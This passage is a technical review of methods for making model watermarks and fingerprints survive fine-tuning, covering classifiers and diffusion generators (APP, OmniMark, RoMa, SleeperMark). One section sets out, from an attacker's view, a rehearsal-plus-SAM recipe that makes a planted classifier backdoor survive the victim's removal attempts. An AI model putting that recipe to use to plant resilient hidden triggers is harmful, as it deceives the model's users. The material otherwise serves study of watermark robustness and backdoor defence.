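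House numbers worked best as secret inputs. Average trigger success across the six attacks fell by only 6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on the ImageNet subset. Laundering has no added pattern to reconstruct here, and it left success at 94% or more on both datasets. But on CIFAR-100, fine-pruning and laundering each reduced trigger success to about 45%.

### What it costs in accuracy

On CIFAR-10, APP reduced the classifier's accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, depending on the secret inputs. Accuracy fell more on the ImageNet subset, from 74.8% to 72.3% with the "TEST" trigger, from 74.5% to 71.5% with noise, and from 74.7% to 73.6% with house numbers. MobileNetV2, a much smaller network, lost 1.3 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its trigger success after fine-tuning was 68%, compared with 24% for ordinary embedding.

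Some attacks also damaged the APP models more than the ordinary ones, which makes APP look better than it should. In the ImageNet test with the noise trigger, adversarial neuron pruning left APP's watermark at 96% but cut the classifier's accuracy to 31%. A real attacker would prune less to keep the model usable. Gan and colleagues tried other pruning thresholds and report that APP kept its advantage.

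The method is fairly tolerant of different perturbation sizes. With the "TEST" trigger on CIFAR-10, they measured average trigger success after the six attacks:

| Perturbation size ε | Trigger success after attacks | Accuracy before attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding | 40.4% | 93.9% |
| 0.005 | 70.7% | 93.5% |
| 0.01 | 80.0% | 93.6% |
| 0.02 | 89.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.04 | 88.5% | 93.3% |

An owner can choose ε by testing how well the watermark survives fine-tuning on their own model, since the value that worked best against fine-tuning also did well against the other attacks. It is less clear how well this choice would work against attacks other than the six tested. None of the six uses SAM itself, which *Enhancing Fine Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Zhu, 2023) combines with fine-tuning to remove hidden trigger behaviour.

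Making a classifier robust to small changes in its input pictures does not have the same effect. Gan and colleagues tried two standard methods of adversarial training, which trains a classifier on pictures altered to mislead it. After fine-tuning, trigger success was 21% with one method and 46% with the other, compared with 57% for ordinary embedding.

A watermark that seems to have disappeared may still be recoverable. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) describes pulling fine-tuned weights back towards the original minimum without retraining on the secret inputs. This is likely to work only if fine-tuning has left the weights in the same valley, so a wider valley should help. The owner also needs the suspect model's weights.

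### Why gradient ascent failed on its own

The first version of APP made the watermark less persistent. Gan and colleagues then tested its two components separately, using the "TEST" trigger on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Trigger success after fine-tuning | Average drop over six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding | 56.8% | 59 points |
| Clean-sample normalisation only | 58.1% | 63 points |
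| Gradient ascent only | 24.2% | 82 points |
| Both | 96.6% | 10 points |

The problem lay in batch normalisation, which many image classifiers use to keep their internal signals at a standard size. During training, each batch-normalisation layer subtracts every channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed over the current batch, so the same picture can produce different signals depending on which other pictures are in the batch. When the network is in use, the layer instead uses running averages stored during training.

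The first version of APP put the secret inputs through the network in a separate batch. Gan and colleagues found that pictures bearing the word "TEST" had clearly different means and variances from clean pictures in the network's ninth layer. This version therefore found and repaired damage in a network normalised for secret inputs, whereas attackers fine-tune on clean pictures and so have a network normalised for those. The most damaging perturbation may differ between the two networks, and a repair made in one might not work in the other.

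To fix this, Gan and colleagues compute the means and variances from clean pictures and use them to normalise the secret inputs, both when finding the perturbation and when training against it. This brings training conditions closer to those of the attack. The correction has no benefit by itself (second row of the table), but gradient ascent does not work without it.

This explains why the first version didn't help, but not quite why it did worse than ordinary embedding. That is probably because ordinary embedding mixes a few secret inputs into batches of clean pictures, so the averages come mostly from clean pictures. Separate batches for the secret inputs would lose that advantage. Gan and colleagues didn't test separate batches without gradient ascent, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the extra damage. They present the mismatch as a conjecture, but the improvement from 24%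 to 97% when they removed it is strong evidence that it matters.

### From classifiers to generators

The same ascent step works with any loss that has a gradient. The owner of an image generator can compute L_w with the frozen extractor, move the generator's weights in the direction that increases L_w, and train the generator to carry the string at the perturbed weights. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* applies this to the image decoder of a latent diffusion model. At every embedding step, its method computes an approximately worst-case change to the decoder's weights and adds a penalty for the watermark loss at the changed weights.

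The batch-normalisation problem mostly disappears in this setting. Stable Diffusion's image decoder uses group normalisation, which computes its averages within each picture, so the other pictures in the batch have no effect. A box-free watermark also needs no special inputs, because the owner trains the mark and the picture quality on the same latents. The owner should still compute the perturbation under the conditions in which people will later fine-tune and use the model.

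The classifier results are probably optimistic for a mark of this kind. Fine-tuning a classifier on clean pictures doesn't directly train it to give "TEST" pictures their true labels, because the training data contain no examples of the trigger. The classifier loses the mark as a side effect of other changes. But when someone fine-tunes a marked image decoder on clean photographs, the loss keeps pushing the weights to remove the pattern. A flat valley lets the weights move further before the extractor fails, but it doesn't stop that push.

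A generator's owner also has less freedom than a classifier's owner, who can choose house numbers instead of random noise as secret inputs and send as many queries as they need. A box-free watermark has to be readable in whatever picture the verifier finds, often from that picture alone. A verifier can identify a stolen classifier from a trigger success rate of 57%, but a bit accuracy of 57% is almost useless for recognising a single picture.

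The size of the perturbation needs separate tuning too. In *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) applied SAM to the ordinary training loss of diffusion models and found that the perturbation strengths normally used for classifiers had almost no effect on flatness. The loss was already much flatter than they expected, probably because a denoiser trains on many noise levels. They had to use much stronger perturbations to flatten it further.

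With those stronger perturbations, SAM made a small diffusion model much less sensitive to changes in its weights. Rounding the weights from 32 bits to 8 raised the ordinary model's FID from 34.5 to 48.0, while the SAM-trained model's went from 9.01 to 8.94. This is evidence that the method can flatten a generator's loss, but Lee and colleagues flattened the loss for making pictures, not L_w. A flat picture loss hurts the watermark owner, because it lets an attacker change the denoiser's weights considerably without spoiling its pictures.

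The gradient of L_w may not be the best direction to train against, since someone without the extractor cannot compute it. *OpenMarkX* (2025), which covers language models, instead takes the direction from text that carries the reverse of the watermark, to approximate how ordinary fine-tuning erases it. For an image generator, the equivalent might be the direction in which training on clean photographs first moves the weights. The owner can compute that direction too, and it is closer to what someone fine-tuning the model will do.

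## OmniMark: gradient ascent in an image generator

OmniMark applies the ascent step to a diffusion model. Fei and colleagues designed it for a developer who licenses Stable Diffusion to many customers and wants the pictures from each copy to carry a different 48-bit fingerprint. The ascent step is optional during training. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, bit accuracy was 83% for the model trained with it and 78% for the model trained without it. How much this five-point difference matters depends on how strict the verifier is and how many pictures the verifier has.

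### One round of training for every copy

Stable Signature requires a new round of fine-tuning for each string. The developer of an OmniMark model instead trains small networks that turn any string into weights for nine convolution layers of the image decoder. A convolution layer slides filters over its input, and each filter has a small grid of weights for every input channel.

During training, each OmniMark layer holds four parallel sets of filters, W⁽¹⁾ to W⁽⁴⁾. Four small networks read the fingerprint m and output scaling factors. One network gives a factor for each set, another for each filter, another for each input channel, and the last for each position in the grid. The layer multiplies every weight by its four factors and adds up the sets:

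W′[j,p,u,v] = Σ_i a_i(m) · b_j(m) · c_p(m) · s_uv(m) · W⁽ⁱ⁾[j,p,u,v],

where j is the filter, p the input channel and (u,v) the position. (The printed formula has the filter network's symbol in place of the channel and position networks' symbols. This must be a slip, because the text defines all four.)

The developer trains the image decoder, the scaling networks and the extractor together, using a new random fingerprint at each step. During training, the developer also applies random edits such as JPEG compression to the pictures before the extractor reads them. To make a copy for a new customer, the developer runs the scaling networks once, which takes less than a tenth of a second, and sends the merged weights W′. The customer receives an ordinary image decoder that runs no slower than the original.

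The filter and channel factors contribute most to bit accuracy. Either one alone gave 99.1%, while the factors for the four sets alone gave 62% and the position factors alone gave 67%. Picture quality also collapsed in the latter two cases, probably because they have too few numbers per layer to carry 48 bits. The full system reached 99.8% bit accuracy on pictures made from COCO captions, with an FID of 27.1, compared with 26.7 for the unmarked model and 27.5 for Stable Signature.

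### The robust embedding, line by line

With the ascent step switched on, each training step runs as follows:

1. The program draws a fingerprint and some photographs, builds the layers from the fingerprint, and has the image decoder rebuild the photographs from their latents.
2. It computes two gradients at the current weights θ: g_i for the image loss and g for the watermark loss L_w.
3. It moves the weights uphill to θ + η₁g.
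4. It computes the gradient of L_w again at the moved weights. Call this g_wc, for worst case.
5. It updates a running average, v ← 0.9v + 0.1g_wc.
6. It returns to θ and sets θ_new = θ − η₂(g_i + g + v).

SAM updates the weights using only the gradient at the perturbed weights, whereas OmniMark adds the ordinary gradient of L_w with equal weight. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) describes a family of methods that mix the ordinary and perturbed gradients in proportions 1 − α and α, with SAM at α = 1. Apart from the running average and the length of the ascent step, OmniMark corresponds to α = ½ with the total doubled. Adding the ordinary gradient reduces the emphasis on flatness relative to embedding the string, but it also trains the string directly at the weights that customers will receive. OmniMark leaves the image loss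 out of the ascent step, as APP does with the classification loss.

The running average has no counterpart in basic SAM. It draws mostly on the last ten or twenty steps, each with a different fingerprint and different photographs, so it should keep the damage common to many fingerprints and cancel what is specific to one. The drawback is that the gradients in v are nine steps old on average, and the weights have moved since. Fei and colleagues don't report a run without the running average, so its contribution is unknown.

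### A perturbation that fades

SAM divides the gradient by its length, so its ascent step always has length ρ. OmniMark's printed step has length η₁‖g‖, which shrinks as the gradient does. To first order,

L_w(θ + η₁g) ≈ L_w(θ) + η₁ g·g = L_w(θ) + η₁‖g‖².

Keeping the loss low at the moved weights therefore means keeping the gradient small. In *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) derive this penalty on the squared gradient norm for unnormalised ascent, and the unsquared penalty, ρ‖g‖, for SAM. They warn that such formulas are poor approximations unless the step is very short.

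OmniMark's updates apply a penalty half as large. The program treats the ascent direction as fixed when it computes g_wc, so the result is about g + η₁Hg, which is the gradient of L_w + (η₁/2)‖g‖². *An SDE for Modeling SAM* (Monzio Compagnoni, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) gets the same factor of a half by modelling training as a continuous random process.

Squaring the gradient norm matters most near a minimum. If ‖g‖ falls from 1 to 0.01, SAM's penalty becomes 100 times smaller and OmniMark's becomes 10,000 times smaller. The gradient of L_w also shrinks as the extractor becomes more confident. For a single bit, the slope of the cross-entropy is 0.047 when the extractor's output is 3 on the correct side of zero, and 0.0025 when it is 6. All else equal, going from 3 to 6 makes the ascent step 19 times shorter, so the model trains against smaller weight changes as it gets better at carrying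 its string.

The step never shrinks to zero, though, because the image loss keeps the gradient of L_w from reaching zero. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues also find that the penalty applies to the gradients of individual batches, which differ even when their average is zero. OmniMark's batches probably differ more than most, because each step uses a new fingerprint.

### Does normalisation matter?

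Dai, Ahn and Sra (2023), in *The Crucial Role of Normalization in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, found that dividing by the gradient's length has two benefits. The first is stability. Unnormalised ascent of step size ρ tightens the limit on the curvature h of a valley that training can settle in, from h < 2/η to

h + ρh² < 2/η.

At a learning rate of 0.001 and an ascent step of 0.05, the highest curvature at which training is stable falls from 2,000 to about 190. This can help the owner by driving training out of the sharpest valleys, but training may diverge if it can't reach a flatter one. Dai and colleagues prove that, for simple bowl-shaped losses, SAM stays near the minimum whenever plain gradient descent would converge.

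The second benefit appears after training has reached a minimum. Large networks usually have connected sets of minima, some flatter than others. SAM's step keeps its full length at a minimum and continues to move the weights towards flatter ones, whereas the step in unnormalised ascent shrinks to nothing and the weights stop moving. Dai and colleagues showed this with a classifier started at a deliberately bad minimum, where it labelled every training picture correctly but only 48% of the test pictures. Plain gradient descent and unnormalised ascent with a small step both stayed there. With a larger step, unnormalised ascent left the set of minima. SAM kept raising the test accuracy while still fitting all the training pictures.

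In ordinary training, removing the normalisation from SAM can make very little difference. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and got a test error of 4.75% without SAM, 3.94% with it, and 4.15% with unnormalised SAM. On CIFAR-100, the error was 19.22% with normalised SAM and 19.30% with the unnormalised version. They had to choose a new step size for the unnormalised version, and warn that removing the normalisation without changing the step size can give worse results.

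These findings are compatible, because gradients are large for much of an ordinary training run and unnormalised ascent has time to work. OmniMark's gradients are probably large at first too, since its extractor can't yet read any fingerprint and L_w is high. Normalisation would matter more later, when the fingerprint is readable and only its robustness to weight changes is left to improve. This is an inference from experiments on classifier accuracy, none of which involved a watermark.

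*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, a 2026 paper by the same first author, also uses an unnormalised step, with η₁ = 0.05. The paper acknowledges that a true worst-case step would have a fixed length, but says the simpler version works well and saves computation. The saving must be tiny, because dividing by a length takes very little computation compared with calculating a second gradient. The paper reports no results for a normalised version, which would be easy to test.

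### What fine-tuning left

Fei and colleagues tested removal by fine-tuning each marked image decoder, assuming the attacker has the encoder. After 10,000 iterations, bit accuracy was about 70% for Stable Signature, 78% for OmniMark without the ascent step, and 83% with it. Sharpness-aware training therefore accounts for less of the advantage over Stable Signature than the rest of OmniMark's design does. That design differs from Stable Signature's in several ways, including the joint training of extractor and image decoder, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

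They then lower the detection threshold to 34 matches out of 48 and report that the ascent step raises the detection rate from 91.15% to 98.88%. They calculate these rates with the binomial formula rather than by counting detected pictures. The new threshold is much more lenient than the 41 matches they use for unattacked models. An unmarked picture has a 0.28% chance of matching at least 34 bits. This meets their stated standard for a successful verification, a false-positive rate below 5%, but a platform that checked a billion unmarked pictures a day would wrongly flag 2.8 million of them instead of about 50.

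At the original threshold, which requires more than 41 matches, the same formula gives much lower detection rates:

| Model after 10,000 iterations | Bit accuracy | At least 34 matches (false positives 0.28%) | At least 42 matches (false positives 0.000005%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | 70% | 52% | 0.4% |
| OmniMark | 78% | 91% | 7% |
| OmniMark with ascent step | 83% | 99% | 27% |

The detection rates in the table are calculated on the assumption that the extractor's errors on different bits are independent. Lowering the threshold to 41 matches would raise the last two figures in the right-hand column to 14% and 42%, but would make false positives six times as common.

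The lenient threshold is even less suitable for tracing a leak, which is what fingerprints are for. With 1,000 customers and a threshold of 34 matches, about 94% of unmarked pictures would match at least one customer's string by chance. The stricter threshold would cut this to 0.005%.

Real detection rates could differ a lot from those in the table, because errors tend to cluster in certain pictures. If fine-tuning left half of OmniMark's pictures at 90% bit accuracy and the other half at 66%, the average would still be 78%, but detection at the strict threshold would be about 40% instead of 7%, and at the lenient one about 65% instead of 91%. Measuring the real rates would require counting the detected pictures after the attack.

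### Using several pictures

The simplest way to use several pictures from one source is to test each one separately. With ten pictures, at least one should pass the strict threshold 53% of the time without OmniMark's ascent step and 96% of the time with it. Testing ten pictures also raises the chance of a false alarm tenfold, to about one in two million.

Adding up the matches across pictures works better, because pictures that narrowly fail still count as evidence. Five pictures have 240 bits, and requiring 162 matches keeps the false-positive rate below 5 in 100 million. If all the bits are independent, OmniMark passes this test more than 99.9% of the time with or without the ascent step, and Stable Signature passes about 82% of the time. The ascent step therefore helps most when the verifier has only one or two pictures, and someone investigating a whole website hardly needs it.

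Pooling relies more heavily on Fei and colleagues' assumption that unmarked pictures give random bits, like coin tosses. If an unmarked generator's consistent style makes the extractor output the same string every time, five of its pictures provide no more evidence than one. The 2026 system has an extractor of the same type, and *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* reports no false matches at the strict threshold in about a million comparisons. That is reassuring for single pictures, although a million comparisons can't confirm a false-match rate much below three in a million. A verifier who wants to pool pictures should run the pooled test on other generators too.

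### A stronger result in 2026

The 2026 system puts the fingerprint into one small module near the end of the image decoder, where the string sets the scale and shift of each channel. Its training doesn't use OmniMark's running average. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, bit accuracy was still above 90%, compared with about seven points lower when the system was trained without the worst-case term.

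The ascent step gave a similar improvement in two different designs. A seven-point gain matters more at this level, because the share of pictures detected at the strict threshold is about 80% at 90% bit accuracy but 27% at 83%. The comparison with OmniMark is less certain, because the fine-tuning may have been more aggressive in one paper than in the other.

An attacker could also target the module directly. When the researchers reset it to random values, bit accuracy fell to 50%, but FID rose from 24 to 96. They conclude that removing the fingerprint this way ruins the model. They did not then fine-tune the damaged image decoder on clean photographs, which might repair the images without restoring the fingerprint.

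Two customers can also attack fingerprints by averaging the weights of their copies, which takes no training and doesn't work on a mark shared by every copy. In tests on five methods, including Stable Signature, averaging left bit accuracy between 71% and 77% for each customer's string and hardly changed picture quality. Two random strings agree in about half their positions, so accuracy would be near 75% if the averaged model kept the shared bits and made the rest random. OmniMark wasn't tested but is probably vulnerable too, because all its copies come from the same underlying filters.

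To prevent averaging, the 2026 system reorders and rescales the module's channels and flips some of their signs, differently for each customer. The changes cancel out within any one copy, so its pictures stay the same. Averaging two copies mixes channels that no longer correspond, which raises FID to 80, compared with 24 without this protection.

### Noise, pruning and flatness

Fei and colleagues also damaged the image decoders without training them. They added random noise to the weights, rounded them to fewer decimal places, and set the smallest to zero. Stable Signature survived all three better than OmniMark, with or without the ascent step. Fei and colleagues discount this result because the damage pushed PSNR below 15 decibels, which makes the pictures useless. That is a fair judgement about attackers, who gain nothing by ruining the model they stole.

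The result still casts doubt on the idea that gradient ascent makes L_w flat in every direction. Random noise tests the average curvature across directions, so OmniMark could be sharper than Stable Signature on average but flatter in the directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights.

But there are other explanations. Noise strong enough to ruin the pictures moves the weights far outside the region that curvature describes. The comparison also depends on scale, because the same amount of noise does less harm to larger weights, and the weights in OmniMark's merged filters may not be the same size as those in Stable Signature's.

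The 2026 tests suggest that the ascent step didn't cause OmniMark's weakness under noise. In those tests, the system trained with the worst-case term did better than Stable Signature under noise and rounding, and it lost to another method only when half the weights were set to zero. OmniMark's weakness may therefore come from its layers, which multiply several fingerprint-dependent factors. Neither paper measures the curvature of L_w, so the ascent step may make fingerprints last longer for some reason other than a flatter minimum.

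## Other ways to train a watermark that survives

Random noise flattens L_w a little in every direction, and gradient ascent flattens it where it rises fastest. Fine-tuning instead moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the new training loss, so an owner who can partly predict that direction may not need a minimum that is flat in every direction. Researchers have smoothed L_w along a line through weight space, simulated fine-tuning before releasing the model, and tied the watermark to a trigger that training on new pictures hardly affects. WaterMAS makes the model's ordinary loss steeper around the marked weights instead of flattening L_w, so that changing those weights harms the model.

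### Smoothing the line between two models

Take two networks of the same design, with weights θ_A and θ_B. The straight line between them consists of the networks

θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ_A + t · θ_B,

where t runs from 0 to 1 and every weight moves steadily from its value in A to its value in B. Measuring a loss at several points along this line shows whether low ground connects the two networks. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) defines the error barrier as the highest error on the line minus the average error at its two ends. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is about zero, which in that paper's experiments meant under 2%.

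Separately trained networks may have a high barrier between them only because their internal units are in a different order. Reordering a network's units changes its position in weight space but not what it computes. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) therefore also measures the barrier after reordering one network's units to match the other's. This problem rarely arises in fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model starts from the marked one and its units presumably stay in place.

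*Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) plots accuracy and loss along the line between an image classifier's weights before and after fine-tuning. The classifiers had a hidden response to a trigger, which is how black-box watermarks work. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed level along the whole line, so it gave the fine-tuner no reason to stop. Meanwhile, the loss on trigger pictures rose gradually, and the hidden response almost disappeared.

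The error barrier is not quite the right measure here, since it compares two networks that both do the task well, and B may have lost the watermark completely. The owner cares more about how soon L_w rises as t increases from 0. If u = θ_B − θ_A is the whole move, then near the marked model

L_w(θ_A + tu) ≈ L_w(θ_A) + t · (g·u) + ½ t² · uᵀHu.

Only the Hessian H's curvature along u affects this loss. An owner who knew u could flatten L_w in that direction and ignore the others.

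In *RoMa*, Xie, Min and colleagues (2025) used linear mode connectivity to study how watermarks in diffusion models fade during fine-tuning. They found that existing methods tend to leave the model in a sharp minimum, and they attribute the watermarks' fragility to this. Their method has two components: embedding functionality, which keeps the watermark reliably detectable, and path-specific smoothness, which smooths the path connected with the watermark so that the mark should fade less as the weights move along it.

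SAM and RoMa therefore make different assumptions about later training. SAM trains the watermark to withstand weight changes in the direction where it finds the loss rises most steeply, even if no fine-tuning would move the weights that way. RoMa smooths the path the weights are expected to take, so it protects the watermark only if later fine-tuning moves them in a similar direction.

Xie and colleagues tested RoMa on MS-COCO-2017, a dataset of everyday scenes, and CUB-200-2011, a dataset of bird photographs. They report that it withstood fine-tuning better than earlier methods and preserved picture quality. In a workshop version of the paper, they report that removing the watermark took at least 32.83 times as many fine-tuning steps as with earlier methods. In the abstract of the later conference version, they omit this number and say only that RoMa outperforms the baselines.

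A ratio like this can make the improvement look larger than it is, because some earlier watermarks disappear almost at once. If a watermark normally lasts 100 fine-tuning steps, one that lasts 33 times as long survives about 3,300. That is enough to withstand a hobbyist's LoRA training, but not a determined attacker who can spend a few hours fine-tuning.

### Practising the fine-tuning before release

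Pham and colleagues wrote from the point of view of an attacker who plants a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret trigger, in a classifier and wants it to survive when the victim fine-tunes the classifier on clean data. An owner with a black-box watermark has the same technical problem. The method, sequential backdoor learning, rehearses the victim's fine-tuning in advance:

1. The attacker divides the pictures into 85% for the first stage of training, 10% for the second, and 5% that the victim will later use to try to remove the backdoor.
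2. In the first stage, the classifier trains for 150 passes on ordinary pictures mixed with trigger pictures, using SAM and a learning rate of 0.01. This gives weights θ₀.
3. In the second stage, it trains for another 100 passes on clean pictures only, at a learning rate of 0.001.

The second stage minimises

L(D₁; θ) + R(θ₀, θ),

where D₁ is the clean set and R is a penalty against forgetting. One version of R, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalises changes to each weight according to how important that weight was in the first stage. The attacker can also leave R out.

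Fine-tuning the finished classifier repeats the second stage of its training. The classifier already fits clean pictures of this kind, so the gradients are small and the weights change little. Pham and colleagues measured the gradients during removal attempts and found that those of conventionally trained classifiers were much larger in the early steps. Rehearsal therefore protects the hidden behaviour by reducing how far the weights move, whereas flattening lets it survive a larger change.

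The paper tests SAM and the rehearsal stage separately, so it is useful evidence about flattening. The table shows trigger success on CIFAR-10, where the trigger was a small coloured square in the corner of the image. Before removal, success was above 99% in every case.

| Training | Fine-tuning, rate 0.005 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | Neural attention distillation | Fine-tuning with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
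| Conventional | 14.1% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Conventional, with SAM | 28.6% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 99.99% |
| Rehearsal, no penalty | 93.7% | 23.2% | 42.2% | 2.8% |
| Rehearsal, EWC penalty | 96.3% | 40.5% | 80.0% | 6.1% |
| Rehearsal and SAM, with or without EWC | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SAM alone hardly helped against ordinary fine-tuning. Rehearsal alone helped a lot at the lower learning rate and less at the higher one. Using both preserved the backdoor completely, with or without the penalty against forgetting.

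SAM may have had so little effect by itself because Pham and colleagues applied it to the whole training loss. Unlike Gan and colleagues' method, this flattens the ordinary loss as well as the watermark loss, which helps the fine-tuner. The rehearsal stage may cancel this disadvantage by removing most of what would make the weights move during fine-tuning.

The pattern reverses in the last column, where only backdoors trained with SAM survived fine-tuning with SAM. Pham and colleagues suggest that ordinary training concentrates the backdoor in units with large weights, which fine-tuning with SAM shrinks. If so, SAM would help the owner for a reason other than flatness.

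The second row may be unreliable, however, because its classifier starts at 90.20% accuracy and 100% trigger success, exactly the figures in another of the paper's tables for a first stage trained without SAM. First stages trained with SAM on the same data reached about 92% accuracy. The match may be a coincidence, or one of the tables may be mislabelled.

The combination worked less well on ImageNet-10, which has ten categories of larger, more varied pictures. The coloured square still worked 77% of the time after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 10% in a conventionally trained model. When the trigger was instead blended faintly over the whole picture, fine-tuning with SAM reduced its success rate to 47%, even though the attacker had trained the model with both SAM and EWC.

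Rehearsal can erase the behaviour it is meant to protect. On CIFAR-10, second-stage learning rates up to 0.005 did no harm, but at 0.01 trigger success fell to 7% before any attack on the classifier. EWC kept it at 82% but reduced accuracy to 85%. The removal attempts never used a rate above 0.01, whereas Gan and colleagues began theirs at 0.05. The rehearsal pictures and the victim's pictures also came from the same collection. A user adapting a model to something new would start with larger gradients, so the results probably overstate how well rehearsal works in that case.

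Rehearsal seems a poor fit for a watermark like Stable Signature's, because training the image decoder on clean photographs until the gradients are small would remove the watermark. The owner could add a penalty to preserve it, but the person who fine-tunes the model later will not use that penalty, so the gradients will be large again.

### Keeping the watermark apart from the content

*SleeperMark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also uses a trigger, but in an image generator. Ordinary prompts produce unmarked pictures. If the verifier starts a prompt with the letter Z inside a rare string of punctuation, the picture carries a 48-bit message. The trigger is meant to have the same effect whatever the rest of the prompt describes, so that teaching the model a new style or subject should disturb that effect less.

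The first training stage does not involve the denoiser. A small network turns a 48-bit message m into a pattern δ, which has the same dimensions as a latent and doesn't depend on the picture. The training program adds δ to the latent of a photograph, and the image decoder turns the result into a marked picture. The encoder then converts this picture back into a latent, from which another network reads the message. The program trains the two small networks together to minimise

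bit error + 10 · pixel error + 0.25 · perceptual error,

so that the message is readable but hard to see. The extractor consists of the original encoder and the network that reads the latent.

In the second stage, the owner fixes one message and its pattern δ, and fine-tunes the denoiser. The training pictures come from 10,000 prompts given to the original model. At each step, the program does the following:

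1. It adds noise to a picture's latent, to a level given by t. In Stable Diffusion, t runs from 0 for almost no noise to about 1,000 for almost nothing else.
2. The denoiser in training and a frozen copy of the original both predict the noise, once with the ordinary prompt and once with the trigger in front of it.
3. From each prediction, the program estimates the clean latent in a single jump:

ẑ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε) / √ᾱ_t,

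where z_t is the noisy latent, ε is the predicted noise and ᾱ_t describes how much of the original signal is left.

4. It adjusts the denoiser to lower the loss

η · w₁(t) · ‖ẑ_trig − (ẑ⁰_trig + δ)‖² + w₂(t) · ‖ẑ_trig − ẑ⁰_trig‖² + ‖ẑ_plain − ẑ⁰_plain‖².

The superscript 0 marks the frozen model's estimates, and η is 0.02 for Stable Diffusion. The first term trains the denoiser to add δ when the prompt contains the trigger, and the last trains it to behave like the original when the prompt does not. The weights w₁ and w₂ change smoothly with t and are equal at t = 250. At t = 50, w₁ is 0.88 and w₂ is 0.12, and at t = 450 these values are reversed. The model therefore denoises as it originally did while it forms the layout of the picture, and adds the pattern near the end, when the single-jump estimate is more accurate.

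Wang and colleagues train only the attention layers in the half of the denoiser that rebuilds detail. Training the attention layers in the other half also embedded the message but changed the pictures much more. With their choice of layers, FID rose from 16.24 to 16.72, and bit accuracy on triggered pictures was 99.2%.

### How SleeperMark stood up to adaptation

Wang and colleagues adapted marked copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in three common ways. They used LoRA to teach the model a cartoon style from about 1,200 pictures. They used DreamBooth, which trains all the denoiser's weights on a few photographs, to teach it a particular subject such as someone's corgi. With ControlNet, which adds layers for an extra input, they taught it to follow an outline drawing. The table gives the share of pictures detected at a false-positive rate below one in a million, which for a 48-bit message requires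 at least 41 matches:

| Adaptation | SleeperMark | WatermarkDM | AquaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 88.3% | 98.0% |
| LoRA, largest updates tested, 2,000 steps | 98.0% | 0% | 0% |
| DreamBooth, 1,000 steps | 93.4% | 21.0% | 0.3% |
| ControlNet, 20,000 steps | 95.5% | 0% | 0% |

AquaLoRA embeds a message in every picture the model makes, while WatermarkDM makes the model produce a fixed picture when given a secret prompt. AquaLoRA's mark was already undetectable after 200 steps of style training. The size of the LoRA updates made little difference to SleeperMark, with detection between 98.0% and 99.3% at 2,000 steps for matrices of every rank from 20 to 640.

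SleeperMark also survived Qi and colleagues' full fine-tuning, so these results don't seem to depend on the original researchers' settings. Small worst-case changes erase the mark, so its persistence must come from something other than a loss that is flat in every direction.

DreamBooth weakened the watermark most, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that detection falls faster when a user trains all the weights. A detection rate of 93% is still ample for a verifier who can generate as many pictures as they like with the suspect model. The watermark survives partly because DreamBooth's usual settings include a loss term that keeps the model able to draw other members of the same category. In the supplement to *SleeperMark*, bit accuracy fell much faster without this term, but by the time it had fallen, the model was no longer useful. After 600 steps, it only reproduced the few photographs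 it had trained on.

The mark also survives changes to the image decoder, which destroy Stable Signature's watermark. Fine-tuning the decoder, or replacing it with any of three public alternatives, left SleeperMark's bit accuracy almost unchanged. The denoiser adds δ to the latent before the image decoder receives it, and any useful replacement decoder must render that latent faithfully.

### What protects the trigger

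Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between SleeperMark and WatermarkDM to what each trigger produces. WatermarkDM ties one trigger to one picture, much as DreamBooth ties a word to a corgi, so the watermark competes with whatever the model learns next. SleeperMark's trigger adds the same pattern to thousands of different scenes, so the model should learn the pattern separately from the scenes.

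To look for evidence of this inside the denoiser, the researchers fine-tuned a marked model on ordinary pictures and, for each weight, divided the change from fine-tuning by the change from watermarking. They report the results in the supplement. A negative average for a layer means that fine-tuning moved it back towards the unmarked model. This effect was strongest in layers that had played little part in carrying the mark. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because dividing by a very small change gives a large ratio. Layers that watermarking hardly changed would tend to show the largest values, whatever fine-tuning did.

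Watermarking caused the largest changes in layers near the end of the denoiser that relate parts of the picture to one another. Fine-tuning counteracted the watermark most in earlier layers that bring in the prompt.

*Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking* (2026) conjectures more generally that persistence depends on whether later training changes the components that produce the watermark, rather than on how many weights it changes. One of SleeperMark's tests supports this. The test used DeepFloyd-IF, which generates a small picture and then enlarges it. The researchers put the mark in the first enlarging network, and fine-tuning the network that makes the small picture had almost no effect on detection.

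The LoRA results fit this explanation less well, since detection stayed above 97% even though the style training added its matrices to attention layers, including the kind that carries SleeperMark's message. Overlap between layers therefore isn't enough to predict whether the mark survives. Two changes to the same layer can point in different directions, and survival depends on how far the new training moves the weights in a direction that affects the mark.

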